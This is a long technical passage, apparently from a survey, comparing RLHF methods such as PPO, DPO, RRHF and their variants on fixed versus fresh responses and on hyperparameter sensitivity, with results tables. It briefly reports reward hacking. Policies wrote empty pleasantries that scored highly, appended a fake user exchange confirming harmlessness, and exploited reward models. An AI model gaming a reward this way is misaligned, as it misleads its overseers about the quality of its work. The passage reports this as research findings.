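| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

In this experiment, DP3O closed only about half the gap to iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods' performance as comparable. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. The policy got worse when the team took the probabilities from an implicit reward model instead of a separate one, so the benefit did not come from softer labels alone.

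## What is lost and gained by training on fixed responses

RRHF and DPO save time by training on responses collected beforehand, but the collection limits what the policy can learn. A label on two poor answers shows only which is less bad. As training changes the policy, its outputs also become less like the collected responses. Several teams have measured the effect of these limits by changing where the responses come from.

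### RRHF with different sources of responses

Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca with RRHF on several collections of responses to the same prompts. The same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the trained policy. Alpaca scored −1.18 before RRHF training.

| Responses used in training | Average score of the best response to each prompt | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
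| The dataset's two responses | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Four from Alpaca | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| The dataset's two and four from Alpaca | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Second round, with four from the newly trained policy | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Third round | −0.65 | −0.94 |
| Online sampling | not reported | 0.34 |
| Online sampling with a KL penalty | not reported | −0.86 |

Training on the dataset's own pairs made Alpaca worse, because RRHF trains a model to imitate the better response in each pair, and those responses scored lower on average than Alpaca's own. Alpaca and the original LLaMA model both finished at −1.31, although LLaMA started at −1.89, so the data determined the final score regardless of the starting model.

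Resampling from the latest policy helped, but less each time. When people compared answers from the first and second rounds, they preferred the second-round answer 10% of the time and called the rest ties.

Yuan's team calls RRHF a "best-of-n learner". Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one that scores highest, so each answer takes n times as much computation to produce. In the first three rows, the trained policy's average score is within 0.07 of the average for the best training responses. RRHF therefore teaches the policy to write in one attempt roughly what best-of-n would have picked from the collection. This is expected, since the SFT loss trains the policy to imitate the best response, but it also means that the best responses in a fixed collection approximately limit how high the policy can score.

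The later rounds fit this account less well, with a gap of 0.29 by the third. Some of that gap may come from the scoring. Policies sometimes learned to follow an answer with an imaginary exchange in which the user confirms that the answer was harmless. The team removed this text from the test responses but left it in the training responses.

To sample online, Yuan's team updated the model every 32 training steps and used it to write new responses. The reward score rose to 0.34, but the replies were strings of thanks and offers of help that answered nothing. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from about 15 to 64. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered perplexity to 20 and gave a reward score of −0.86, higher than the scores of both RRHF on fixed responses and the team's PPO policy, which scored −1.03. However, the −0.86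 came from the reward model used in training, and the human comparisons did not include this version.

Training on fixed responses took four to six hours on eight GPUs, compared with about 30 hours for online sampling. Including the four to six hours spent generating the fixed responses, the total was 8 to 12 hours. At those rates, three rounds with fresh responses would take 24 to 36 hours, so resampling would lose most of the time saved.

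### Responses missing from DPO's data

DPO has no imitation term, so the best stored response does not anchor the policy as it does in RRHF. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu, Fu and colleagues, argues that DPO can therefore favor responses that nobody has judged. According to the paper's theorem, any policy that PPO finds by optimizing a reward model trained on the pairs also minimizes the DPO loss, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss are beyond PPO's reach. The proof uses three possible responses and a single preference pair, in which response 1 beats response 2:

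| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the preference data contains only one pair, in which response 1 is preferred to response 2, and the reference model gives those two equal probability and response 3 none. If the policy gives response 1 a probability of a and response 2 a probability of b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive, so the policy can give response 1 only 10% and response 3 the other 90%. PPO cannot produce that policy, because the best policy for any reward multiplies each reference probability by some factor, which leaves response 3 at zero.

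The counterexample depends on the reference model giving response 3 a probability of zero, which DPO's derivation rules out. Suppose the reference model instead gives the three responses probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The DPO loss does not change, because response 3 does not appear in it. The policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 still minimizes the loss, so the argument's claim about DPO still holds.

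*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version. It assumes that every reference probability is positive, that no response appears in more than one pair, and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. Under these assumptions, a policy minimizes the DPO loss if it never generates a rejected response and gives every preferred response some probability, however small. Such a policy can put nearly all of its probability on responses outside the dataset. Beta affects how fast training approaches such a policy but not where training ends up. Real networks cannot set each probability separately, but Fisch and colleagues point out that these networks have billions of parameters, while each pair usually has only one or a few labels.

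Even if response 3 has a reference probability of only 0.01, PPO, like DPO, can end up writing it 90% of the time if the reward model overrates it enough. At a beta of 0.5, the reward model would have to score response 3 about 3.05 higher than response 1. The reward model's loss does not prevent this error, because the single label does not cover response 3. PPO still has some protection, because only a large error would have this effect. If the reward model scored responses 1 and 3 equally and response 2 far lower, PPO's best policy would write response 3 only 2% of the time. The DPO loss is the same whether response 3's probability is 2% or 90%.

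Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object to the counterexample for other reasons. It requires arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward and labelers who never disagree. They prove, without either assumption, that the methods differ in the coverage they need. Coverage is a limit on how many times more likely any response can be under a policy than under the reference model. DPO needs this limit to hold for every possible policy, while online RLHF needs it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

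In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the rarest response has a reference probability of 0.2, so no policy can make any response more than five times as likely. For real text, the limit can be so large that the guarantee is useless. The guarantee for online RLHF can also be weak, because a policy with a modest KL divergence may still make a few responses much more likely.

The difference arises from how each method restrains the policy. PPO estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own responses, so the penalty rises when the policy drifts into new text. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the stored pairs. Song and colleagues tested a remedy called HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabeled responses. HyPO beat DPO on Reddit summaries and general chat, so fresh samples can help even without reward scores. On the summaries,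 HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model.

Xu's team ran a small simulation with eight prompts, eight possible responses and preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23, so DPO can do this even when the reference model gives the response a nonzero probability. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

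Moving probability to unseen responses can also help. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, the ideal policy makes both less likely and produces something better. Song's team shows that DPO can do this when the network generalizes correctly from the pairs to better responses outside the data. The probability may instead go to the response that was already most likely under the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this as a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability to that response from nearly all others.

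### Matching the data to the policy

If DPO goes wrong because the stored responses differ from what the policy writes, bringing the two closer together should help. Xu's team tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting policy was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca's data. The table gives helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset:

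| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after SFT on the dataset's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
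| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

The extra SFT improved DPO on both measures, which supports the mismatch explanation. But imitating safe responses also teaches safety directly, so a smaller mismatch may not explain all of the 16.4-point gain.

Removing pairs of two unsafe responses helped further and made DPO's policy more helpful than the first PPO policy, though much less safe. Removing pairs of two safe responses made the policy safer but much less helpful, because the team had labeled only those pairs by helpfulness and the remaining labels reflected only safety.

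For iterative DPO, Xu's team started with the model that had received the extra SFT, generated new responses, and labeled them with a learned reward model. After each round, the latest policy became the new reference model. Safety reached PPO's level by the second round, but the answers stayed much less helpful than PPO's. Both methods used a learned reward model, so that alone cannot explain the difference in helpfulness.

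The experiment also changed several things at once, since iterative DPO used new responses, new labels and a reference model that changed between rounds. Because beta only penalizes movement from the latest reference model, the policy could move further over four rounds than in one.

### The same loss on fresh responses

DPO and PPO differ in both the loss and the source of the responses. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) separates these two differences by adding a third method. It uses the DPO loss, but the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model picks the winner. All three methods started from the same budget of 50,000 labeled pairs.

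The team chose four tasks in which a program could calculate the true reward. The policy had to use many different nouns, include as many as possible of 30 common words, write text that a larger language model finds much more likely than a smaller one does, or solve arithmetic expressions step by step. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Different nouns | Common words | Larger against smaller model | Arithmetic |
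|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO loss on fresh responses | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Training on fresh responses improved results with the DPO loss on every task. PPO also trained on fresh responses and used a fixed reward model, yet it came last on two tasks and second on the others. Sampling from the policy therefore explains much of stored-pair DPO's shortfall, but it does not guarantee a good result. The models were very small, with 1.3 billion parameters for arithmetic and 125 million for the other tasks. Singhal and colleagues generally found the DPO loss more stable than PPO.

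Fresh responses also created a problem for the reward model, which had learned from pairs collected before training. As the policy changed, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's new responses generally fell, at times to about 50%, no better than guessing. The D2PO method therefore collects a few new labels during training and uses them to update the reward model, which then labels many more responses. On the common-words task, D2PO needed about 100 new labels to reach a score that took about 300 when the policy trained on the new labels alone. On a more realistic chat task, D2PO improved the reward it was training for but did not consistently improve AlpacaEval scores.

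*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) warns that iterative DPO with labels from a weaker model may produce worse results unless developers keep updating the labeling model as the policy changes.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their offline and online runs used the same loss and differed only in where the responses came from. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses toward a fixed value instead of widening it without limit. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" model stood in for human judges, and most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

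On all four datasets, online training generally gave a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and a higher peak win rate, even though the team tried more settings for the offline runs. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimized. The team compared them at equal KL divergence and did not account for the extra computation that online training needs.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether the online policy did better because it saw a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training on them in the original order reproduces the online run, because the starting policy and every update are the same. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, although the responses and labels had not changed. The shuffled run came close to the online one only on data from Chatbot Arena.

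Performance depended mostly on whether the policy was trained on each response at about the time it would have generated it. Light shuffling did no harm, so the timing did not have to be exact. This is consistent with PPO's ability to take several steps on each batch before discarding it.

Better responses did not make offline training match online training. When both responses in every pair came from the end of a successful online run, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT policy. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT policy worked better, probably because they resembled what the policy would write early in training.

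This seems to conflict with the RRHF results, where better stored responses gave a better policy. The methods' different losses probably explain this. RRHF imitates the best response, so it can learn from good text that the policy would rarely write, while IPO only widens the gap between two responses. When Tang's team replaced IPO with simple imitation of the preferred response, training on the shuffled data roughly matched online training.

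Larger policies narrowed the gap between shuffled and online data on two of the three tasks tested. The gap between ordinary offline data and online data also shrank, but much more slowly, so a larger model may not be enough to close it.

### Better ranking and worse writing

In Tang's experiments, the offline policies' implicit rewards ranked the dataset's pairs correctly 60% to 70% of the time, while the online policies' accuracy stayed a little below 50%. The online policies still wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate.

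In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. Stopping when held-out accuracy was highest would therefore have meant stopping after the win rate had started to fall.

In the matching GRPO run, the reward-model score and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested. That favors online training at larger KL divergences, but at small ones DPO had the higher win rate for the same divergence, the opposite of Tang's result. The teams used different losses and models. In the newer experiment, DPO also learned directly from human labels, while GRPO relied on a reward model.

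With each method tuned, neither online nor offline training was consistently better. GPT-5.2 judged the following win rates against the SFT model:

| Method | Helpful and Harmless test | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 68.7% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 69.3% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 73.3% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 77.9% |

Ultra-DPO trains on stored human-labeled pairs with the DPO loss and also on two fresh responses that the policy generates for each prompt. The implicit reward learned from the labels scores the fresh responses, so the method needs no separate reward model. A fresh response becomes more likely if training has already raised its probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the average for that prompt.

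The extra term works only at a small weight. At a weight of 0.03, the win rate reached 87.8%. At 0.05, it rose to 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%, and at 0.10 it ended at 2.2%. The implicit reward ranked the fresh responses poorly, matching GPT-5.2's rankings on 60.3% of pairs early in training and 54.6% at the end.

The paper also reports that, as KL divergence grew, the policies trained by online methods ranked fewer than half of the held-out human pairs correctly. He and colleagues took this as a sign that the policies were exploiting the reward model. Tang's online policies had similarly low accuracy but produced better responses, so low ranking accuracy alone is weak evidence of exploitation.

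### The advantages of fixed responses

DPO used much less compute than the other methods in the Ultra-DPO experiments. One run on the Helpful and Harmless data took 18.7 GPU-hours, compared with 27.9 for Ultra-DPO, 30.6 for GRPO and 58.1 for PPO. The GRPO and PPO figures include the time to train their reward model. None of the figures include collecting the dataset, which all the methods used.

The saving matters most when each response is expensive to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent for long research tasks, trained with DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. Its developers had the SFT model attempt each task several times, then paired the two best attempts with the two worst. They kept about 21,000 pairs after dropping those without a clear difference in score.

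A developer can also reuse stored responses. Trying five values of beta with DPO takes five training runs on one dataset, while PPO has to generate new responses for every run. Stored responses can also come from a better writer than the policy, as when Yuan's team used ChatGPT's answers to train Wombat. Zhao and colleagues point out that online preference training is limited by what the policy produces. If the policy writes a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, sampling will rarely find it, but a stored dataset can include it from the start. Tang's results suggest that a loss with an imitation term, such as RRHF's, is more likely to benefit from such an answer.

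Fixed data is easier to inspect before it affects the policy. Xu's team could find and remove pairs in which both responses were unsafe because the whole dataset existed before training began. With PPO, a developer can check the prompts and the reward model in advance, but not the responses, because the policy generates them during training.

Finally, a fixed dataset offers partial protection because it gives the policy no live reward model to exploit. Yuan's team reported empty pleasantries only from online sampling. But in the Ultra-DPO experiments, DPO's win rate still fell at high KL divergence, even though the policy trained on human labels with no reward model.

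## Sensitivity to the learning rate and other settings

People call a training method "sensitive" when it has many settings to choose, when only a narrow range of values works, or when values outside that range give disastrous results instead of slightly worse ones. These problems don't always occur together, so a method with a single setting can still be hard to use if most values of that setting ruin the model.

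Developers look for good values with a sweep, in which they train several models that differ in one setting and compare them. Sensitivity therefore matters more when each run takes a lot of compute. In He and colleagues' experiments, a PPO run took about three times as many GPU-hours as a DPO run.

### The settings of each method

The table lists the main settings from the three original recipes. The PPO column describes the reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT, as Ouyang and colleagues report it. Learning rates are usually written in scientific notation, where 1e-6 means 0.000001.

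| Setting | PPO (InstructGPT) | RRHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the policy | Chosen by a sweep | 2e-5 | 1e-6 |
| Learning rate of the value model | 9e-6, or 5e-6 with the largest policy | None | None |
| Batch size | 512 responses, in groups of 64 | 64 prompts | 64 pairs |
| Amount of training | 256,000 responses | Three passes | Varied by task |
| Strength of the KL penalty (beta) | 0.02 | None | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries |
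| Clip range | 0.2 | None | None |
| Sampling temperature during training | 1 | None | None |
| Weight of an added loss | 27.8 | 1 | None |

The added loss in InstructGPT continues training the policy on text from GPT-3's original training data, while RRHF's added loss trains it to imitate the best response. PPO also has a setting λ, which controls how credit is spread over tokens, and its reward model has its own learning rate and number of training passes. By a simple count, PPO has about twice as many settings as either of the other methods.

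Some RRHF settings apply before training, when the responses are collected. Yuan and colleagues chose a search method, four responses per prompt, a temperature of 0.8, a diversity penalty of 1.0 and a limit of 128 tokens. DPO users make similar choices only if they generate their own pairs, because the creators of a downloaded dataset have already made them.

RRHF's learning rate is 20 times DPO's and looks like a rate for SFT. Yuan's team reports that RRHF converges well with the same settings as SFT. The gap matters because the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move. InstructGPT used the Adam optimizer and DPO used RMSprop, and both divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying the whole loss by ten hardly changes the step.

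### Why a bad step does more damage in PPO

In PPO, the policy generates its own training data, so an error in one update changes the data for the next. In the three-response example, the policy starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for A, B and C, and the advantages are 1.1, 0.1 and −0.9. Suppose a batch of four responses contains B, B, B and C. Such a batch is plausible, since 41% of four-response batches contain no A.

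The batch contains one mildly good response and one bad one, so the policy gradient mostly raises B and lowers C. What happens next depends on the step size. Here each response again has one adjustable number, and the two learning rates are 1 and 20:

| | A | B | C | Chance that the next four responses include A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 59% |
| After a small step | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
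| After a large step | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.001 | 13% |

The large step raises the average reward from −0.1 to about 0.03, so a developer watching the reward would see an improvement. But the policy now rarely generates the best response, and it can't learn from a response it doesn't generate. Clipping would not have prevented this, because every probability ratio is 1 at the first step on a batch and the clip has no effect.

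The reward model and the value model make the loop worse. After a jump, the policy may produce text that the reward model overrates, and later updates then push it further in the same direction. The value model has learned to predict rewards for the old policy's responses, so after a jump its predictions are wrong and distort the advantages for the next update. Rafailov and colleagues add that the value model can be hard to train in any case.

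RRHF and DPO have no such loop. If a bad step left a DPO policy at 0.03, 0.96 and 0.001, the next pass would still include the stored pair in which A beats B. That pair's gradient weight would have grown from 0.5 to about 0.77, at a beta of 0.5, because the policy now ranks the pair wrongly. RRHF would also counter the bad step, through its ranking loss and its imitation of A.

This protection covers only the stored responses, so a bad learning rate can still damage what the policy writes elsewhere.

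### Sweeps of PPO's learning rate and KL penalty

Yuan et al. (2023) and Rafailov et al. (2023) both used PPO's reputation for being hard to train to argue for their simpler methods, RRHF and DPO respectively. Yuan et al. write that "PPO is sensitive to hyperparameters", and Rafailov et al. call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure". Neither paper reports a learning-rate sweep for PPO.

The RRHF paper contains some evidence that PPO can make progress without settings tuned for the model. Its PPO baseline used settings that a public library, trlX, provided for a different model with 6 billion parameters, yet PPO improved the average reward of all three starting models. The reward rose from −1.89 to −1.62 for LLaMA, from −1.18 to −1.03 for Alpaca, and from −1.46 to −1.25 for a version of Alpaca with extra fine-tuning. Nobody knows how much more it would have risen with better-tuned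 settings.

The strongest evidence that PPO works only within a narrow range of learning rates comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang's team swept the policy's learning rate from 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5 for the 1.3-billion- and 6-billion-parameter models. When they trained with PPO alone, every run with a rate above 8.05e-6 diverged, meaning that training broke down. That threshold is only about three times the lowest rate they tried. Runs that also trained on GPT-3's original data were less sensitive to the rate. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the team was able to test only two rates, 2.55e-6 and 3.74e-6.

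A learning rate that works in one set-up may make training diverge in another. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports successful policy training at 1e-5, a rate at which plain PPO diverged for InstructGPT. The two teams used different models, and Xu's team, which trained successfully at that rate, also took four steps per batch instead of eight and normalized both the advantages and the value model's targets.

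The KL penalty needed tuning as well. Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rate models trained with different values of beta, and found that about 0.01 and 0.02 worked best, while 0 and 2 both gave poor results. A beta of 0 lets the policy drift, and a beta of 2 keeps it from changing much. The width of the good range between them is hard to judge from these figures.

A larger penalty also could not replace the added training on ordinary text. PPO made InstructGPT worse at some standard reading comprehension tests. Raising beta, the penalty's coefficient, to 2 (100 times the default) did not fix this and sharply reduced the reward. On the smallest model, adding the original training data with a weight of 20 or more restored the lost performance.

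Several other settings had little effect. A weight of 27.8 on the pretraining data worked for all model sizes from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, and human ratings barely changed with its exact value. Different amounts of fine-tuning before PPO gave similar results. Changing the reward model's learning rate by up to 50% left its performance about the same, though training it for more than one pass through its data quickly led to overfitting. PPO seems to be sensitive mainly to a few settings, including the policy's learning rate and the KL penalty.

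Public libraries now provide defaults that earlier users have tuned. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a new method called KLQ, which also samples from the policy but learns by predicting the value of each possible next token. They used the TRL library's default PPO settings for a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and dialogue. PPO's reward rose on both tasks, and KLQ reached a similar training reward with the same defaults, even though earlier users had tuned them for PPO.

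The same experiments show why small sweeps can mislead. With only one run per value, a sweep can't distinguish a better setting from chance variation. When Brown and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, reward did not rise steadily with distance from the SFT model, although it should have if the penalty were the only thing changing. They attribute the irregularity to training noise, and they lacked the computing power to repeat each run many times.

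### Batch size and normalization in programming tasks

Xu's team found that PPO can also fail because of choices that a training recipe leaves out, which a sweep over known settings would not test. They trained Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter programming model, on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. A problem counts as solved if any of five attempts passes all the tests. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the Helpful and Harmless data and scored it with a separate reward model not used in training.

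They started with PPO at a batch size of 64 and added three changes one after another:

| Training | Dialogue reward | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Also with larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
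| Also with a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

The first version of PPO cut the model's ability to solve introductory problems by more than half. With all three changes, the PPO-trained model solved more problems than the SFT model at every level, and more than twice as many at competition level. On dialogue, the first version already worked and the changes added almost nothing, so testing PPO only on dialogue would have suggested that these settings don't matter.

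Advantage normalization shifts and rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The programming reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. Most batches would contain a few large rewards among many zeros, and the number of large rewards would vary by chance, so the raw advantages would swing widely between batches. This may be why normalization helped much more with programming than with dialogue. Brown's team notes that the TRL library also normalizes advantages and describes the step as important.

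Larger batches help for a related reason. The SFT model solved 3.9% of competition problems in five attempts, so a single attempt must succeed less often. A batch of 64 attempts would contain two or three correct programs at most, while a batch of 512, the team's default, might contain up to 20. In the small example above, a batch of four missed response A 41% of the time, but a batch of 32 would miss it less than 0.1% of the time.

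The third change gradually updates the reference model so that it follows the policy. With a fixed reference model, the KL penalty keeps pulling the policy back toward the SFT model, which can make it harder to learn a difficult task that requires the policy to change a lot. Iterative DPO similarly replaces the reference model after each round.

On CodeContest, a harder set of problems, the first version of PPO raised the share of problems solved in 10 attempts from 0.9% to 4.3% but lowered the share solved in 1,000 attempts from 12.0% to 7.7%. The policy solved some problems more reliably, but its attempts became less varied, so it missed others that it had sometimes solved before. The full recipe improved both figures, to 6.8% and 21.4%.

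Xu's team added the changes in a fixed order, so the table does not show how much each would contribute alone. For instance, larger batches might have prevented the collapse even without normalization. The experiment still shows that a weak PPO result can come from the training setup, so the setup is worth checking in any comparison where PPO does badly.

### A search across many algorithms

The largest search is in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025). The team, mainly at Google, compared 17 algorithms by its own count, including PPO and DPO. It did more than 3,500 training runs, all on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, using over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips.

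There were three tasks. Two involved summarizing Reddit posts, one with a learned reward model and the other with a rule that combined overlap with a reference summary and a penalty for length. The third used Anthropic's dialogues and a learned reward model. For each algorithm and task, the team planned a grid of three values for each of three settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1e-7, 1e-6, 1e-5 |
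| Weight of the KL term | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 |
| PPO only: sampling temperature | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| DPO only: additional weight for staying close to the SFT model | 0, 0.1, 0.5 |

The best combinations for PPO and DPO were:

| Task | Method | Learning rate | KL weight | Third setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, rule-based reward | PPO | 1e-7 | 0.05 | Temperature 2 |
| Summaries, reward model | PPO | 1e-6 | 0.1 | Temperature 2 |
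| Dialogue, reward model | PPO | 1e-7 | 0.1 | Temperature 1 |
| Summaries, rule-based reward | DPO | 1e-7 | 0.05 | Weight 0 |
| Summaries, reward model | DPO | 1e-7 | 0.3 | Weight 0 |
| Dialogue, reward model | DPO | 1e-7 | 0.3 | Weight 0.5 |

Low learning rates did best almost everywhere. Of the 48 best combinations the paper lists across 16 algorithms, 33 used a learning rate of 1e-7 and none used 1e-5. Because 1e-7 was the lowest value in the grid, the true optimum may be lower still. DPO's original default was ten times higher, at 1e-6. The lowest rate was best for DPO on all three tasks and for PPO on two of them, so the two methods did not differ much here.

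Spangher and colleagues suggest that small steps and a strong KL penalty each restrain the policy, and that using both may restrain it too much. If so, the best learning rate depends on the KL weight, and sweeping one while holding the other fixed can miss the best pair. They say that the best KL weights tended to be low, but DPO's best weight was the highest value tested on two of the three tasks.

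To rank the algorithms, the team took the best run of each and had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compare its responses with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are the win rates for the top algorithms, PPO and one relative of RRHF:

| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, sampled online | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
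| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, without PPO's clipping. PPO came tenth of the 18 algorithms in the full table on summaries and tied for sixth on dialogue. DPO's win rate was 11 points higher than PPO's on summaries and 10 points higher on dialogue. With 200 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of almost 5 points, so DPO's lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time.

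These results provide little evidence about offline DPO. The team's version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so the policy affected its own training data, as in PPO. The additional weight in that version also can't be the usual beta, because when beta is zero, the ordinary DPO loss is the same for every policy and the model would learn nothing.

The search did not include RRHF. The most similar methods it included were best-of-n cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the best of several sampled responses, and SLiC, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Cloning corresponds roughly to RRHF's imitation term, and SLiC to its ranking loss. Cloning did much better than SLiC on summaries.

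The search evidently went beyond the grid described, which accounts for fewer than 1,500 runs and does not include 5e-7, the best learning rate in nine cases. Giving each algorithm an equal search budget may also have favored simpler ones. The three settings searched cover most of what a REINFORCE user has to choose, but they leave out PPO's clip range, batch size and value model, and batch size was one of the settings that fixed PPO's poor performance in Xu's experiments.

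The paper reports only the best run for each algorithm, so its tables don't show whether a method worked at all 27 points of the grid or at just one. Runs can fail badly, though. In one example of failed output, a model answered a request for a summary by repeating the fragment "increa" over and over.

### How far DPO works without tuning

Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO did as well as PPO or better "with almost no tuning of hyperparameters". Their procedure mostly supports this. They used one learning rate and one batch size for all tasks and did not seriously tune beta, whereas they did tune PPO in the movie-review experiment. But they used a beta of 0.5 for summaries instead of the default 0.1, without explaining why.

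In theory, a fivefold change in beta has a large effect. For the implicit reward gap between A and B to settle at 1, the gap between their log-ratios must reach 1 divided by beta. With a beta of 0.5, the log-ratio gap is 2, and A ends up about three times as likely as B. With a beta of 0.1, the gap is 10, and A ends up about 8,800 times as likely.

In practice, the effect can be much smaller. Xu's team trained PPO and DPO with several values of beta on the Helpful and Harmless data and on APPS, this time using a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama and averaging over the three levels of difficulty:

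| Task and method | Beta = 0 | Beta = 0.05 | Beta = 0.1 | Beta = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue reward, PPO | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| Dialogue reward, DPO | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| Problems solved, PPO | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| Problems solved, DPO | – | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

DPO was less sensitive to beta than PPO in this test. Over a fourfold range of beta, DPO's dialogue reward varied by 0.014 and PPO's by 0.091, and DPO's results also varied less on the programming problems. However, PPO's worst dialogue score was higher than DPO's best.

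Xu's team found that PPO scored 0.705 on dialogue without a KL penalty, close to its best result, whereas InstructGPT did badly without one (beta = 0). Reward over-optimization could explain the difference, because Xu's team scored outputs with a reward model and Ouyang's team used human ratings.

A likely reason for DPO's steadiness is that training stopped long before the policy reached the point that beta defines. Xu's team trained for two passes over the dialogue data at a learning rate of 1e-6. Such a short run with small steps limits how far the policy moves, so beta matters less. If this explanation is right, beta should matter more when training is longer or the learning rate is higher.

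The other DPO settings were tuned more than "almost no tuning" suggests. Xu's team tried a range of batch sizes and reported the best result. They trained for only one pass on the programming tasks because DPO was already making the model worse. Lambert's account of the early open models shows that the learning rate matters too.

DPO's worst failure in these experiments came from the choice of reference model. Xu's team ran both methods on APPS from two versions of the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, one with SFT on programming solutions and one without:

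| Method | Problems solved, without SFT | Problems solved, with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.24% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 13.8% | 15.1% |

PPO could start with or without the SFT stage, but DPO almost completely failed without it. Sweeping beta would not reveal this problem. DPO was the more fragile method here, although PPO usually has that reputation. The result fits the evidence that DPO performs worse when its stored responses differ from what the model writes.

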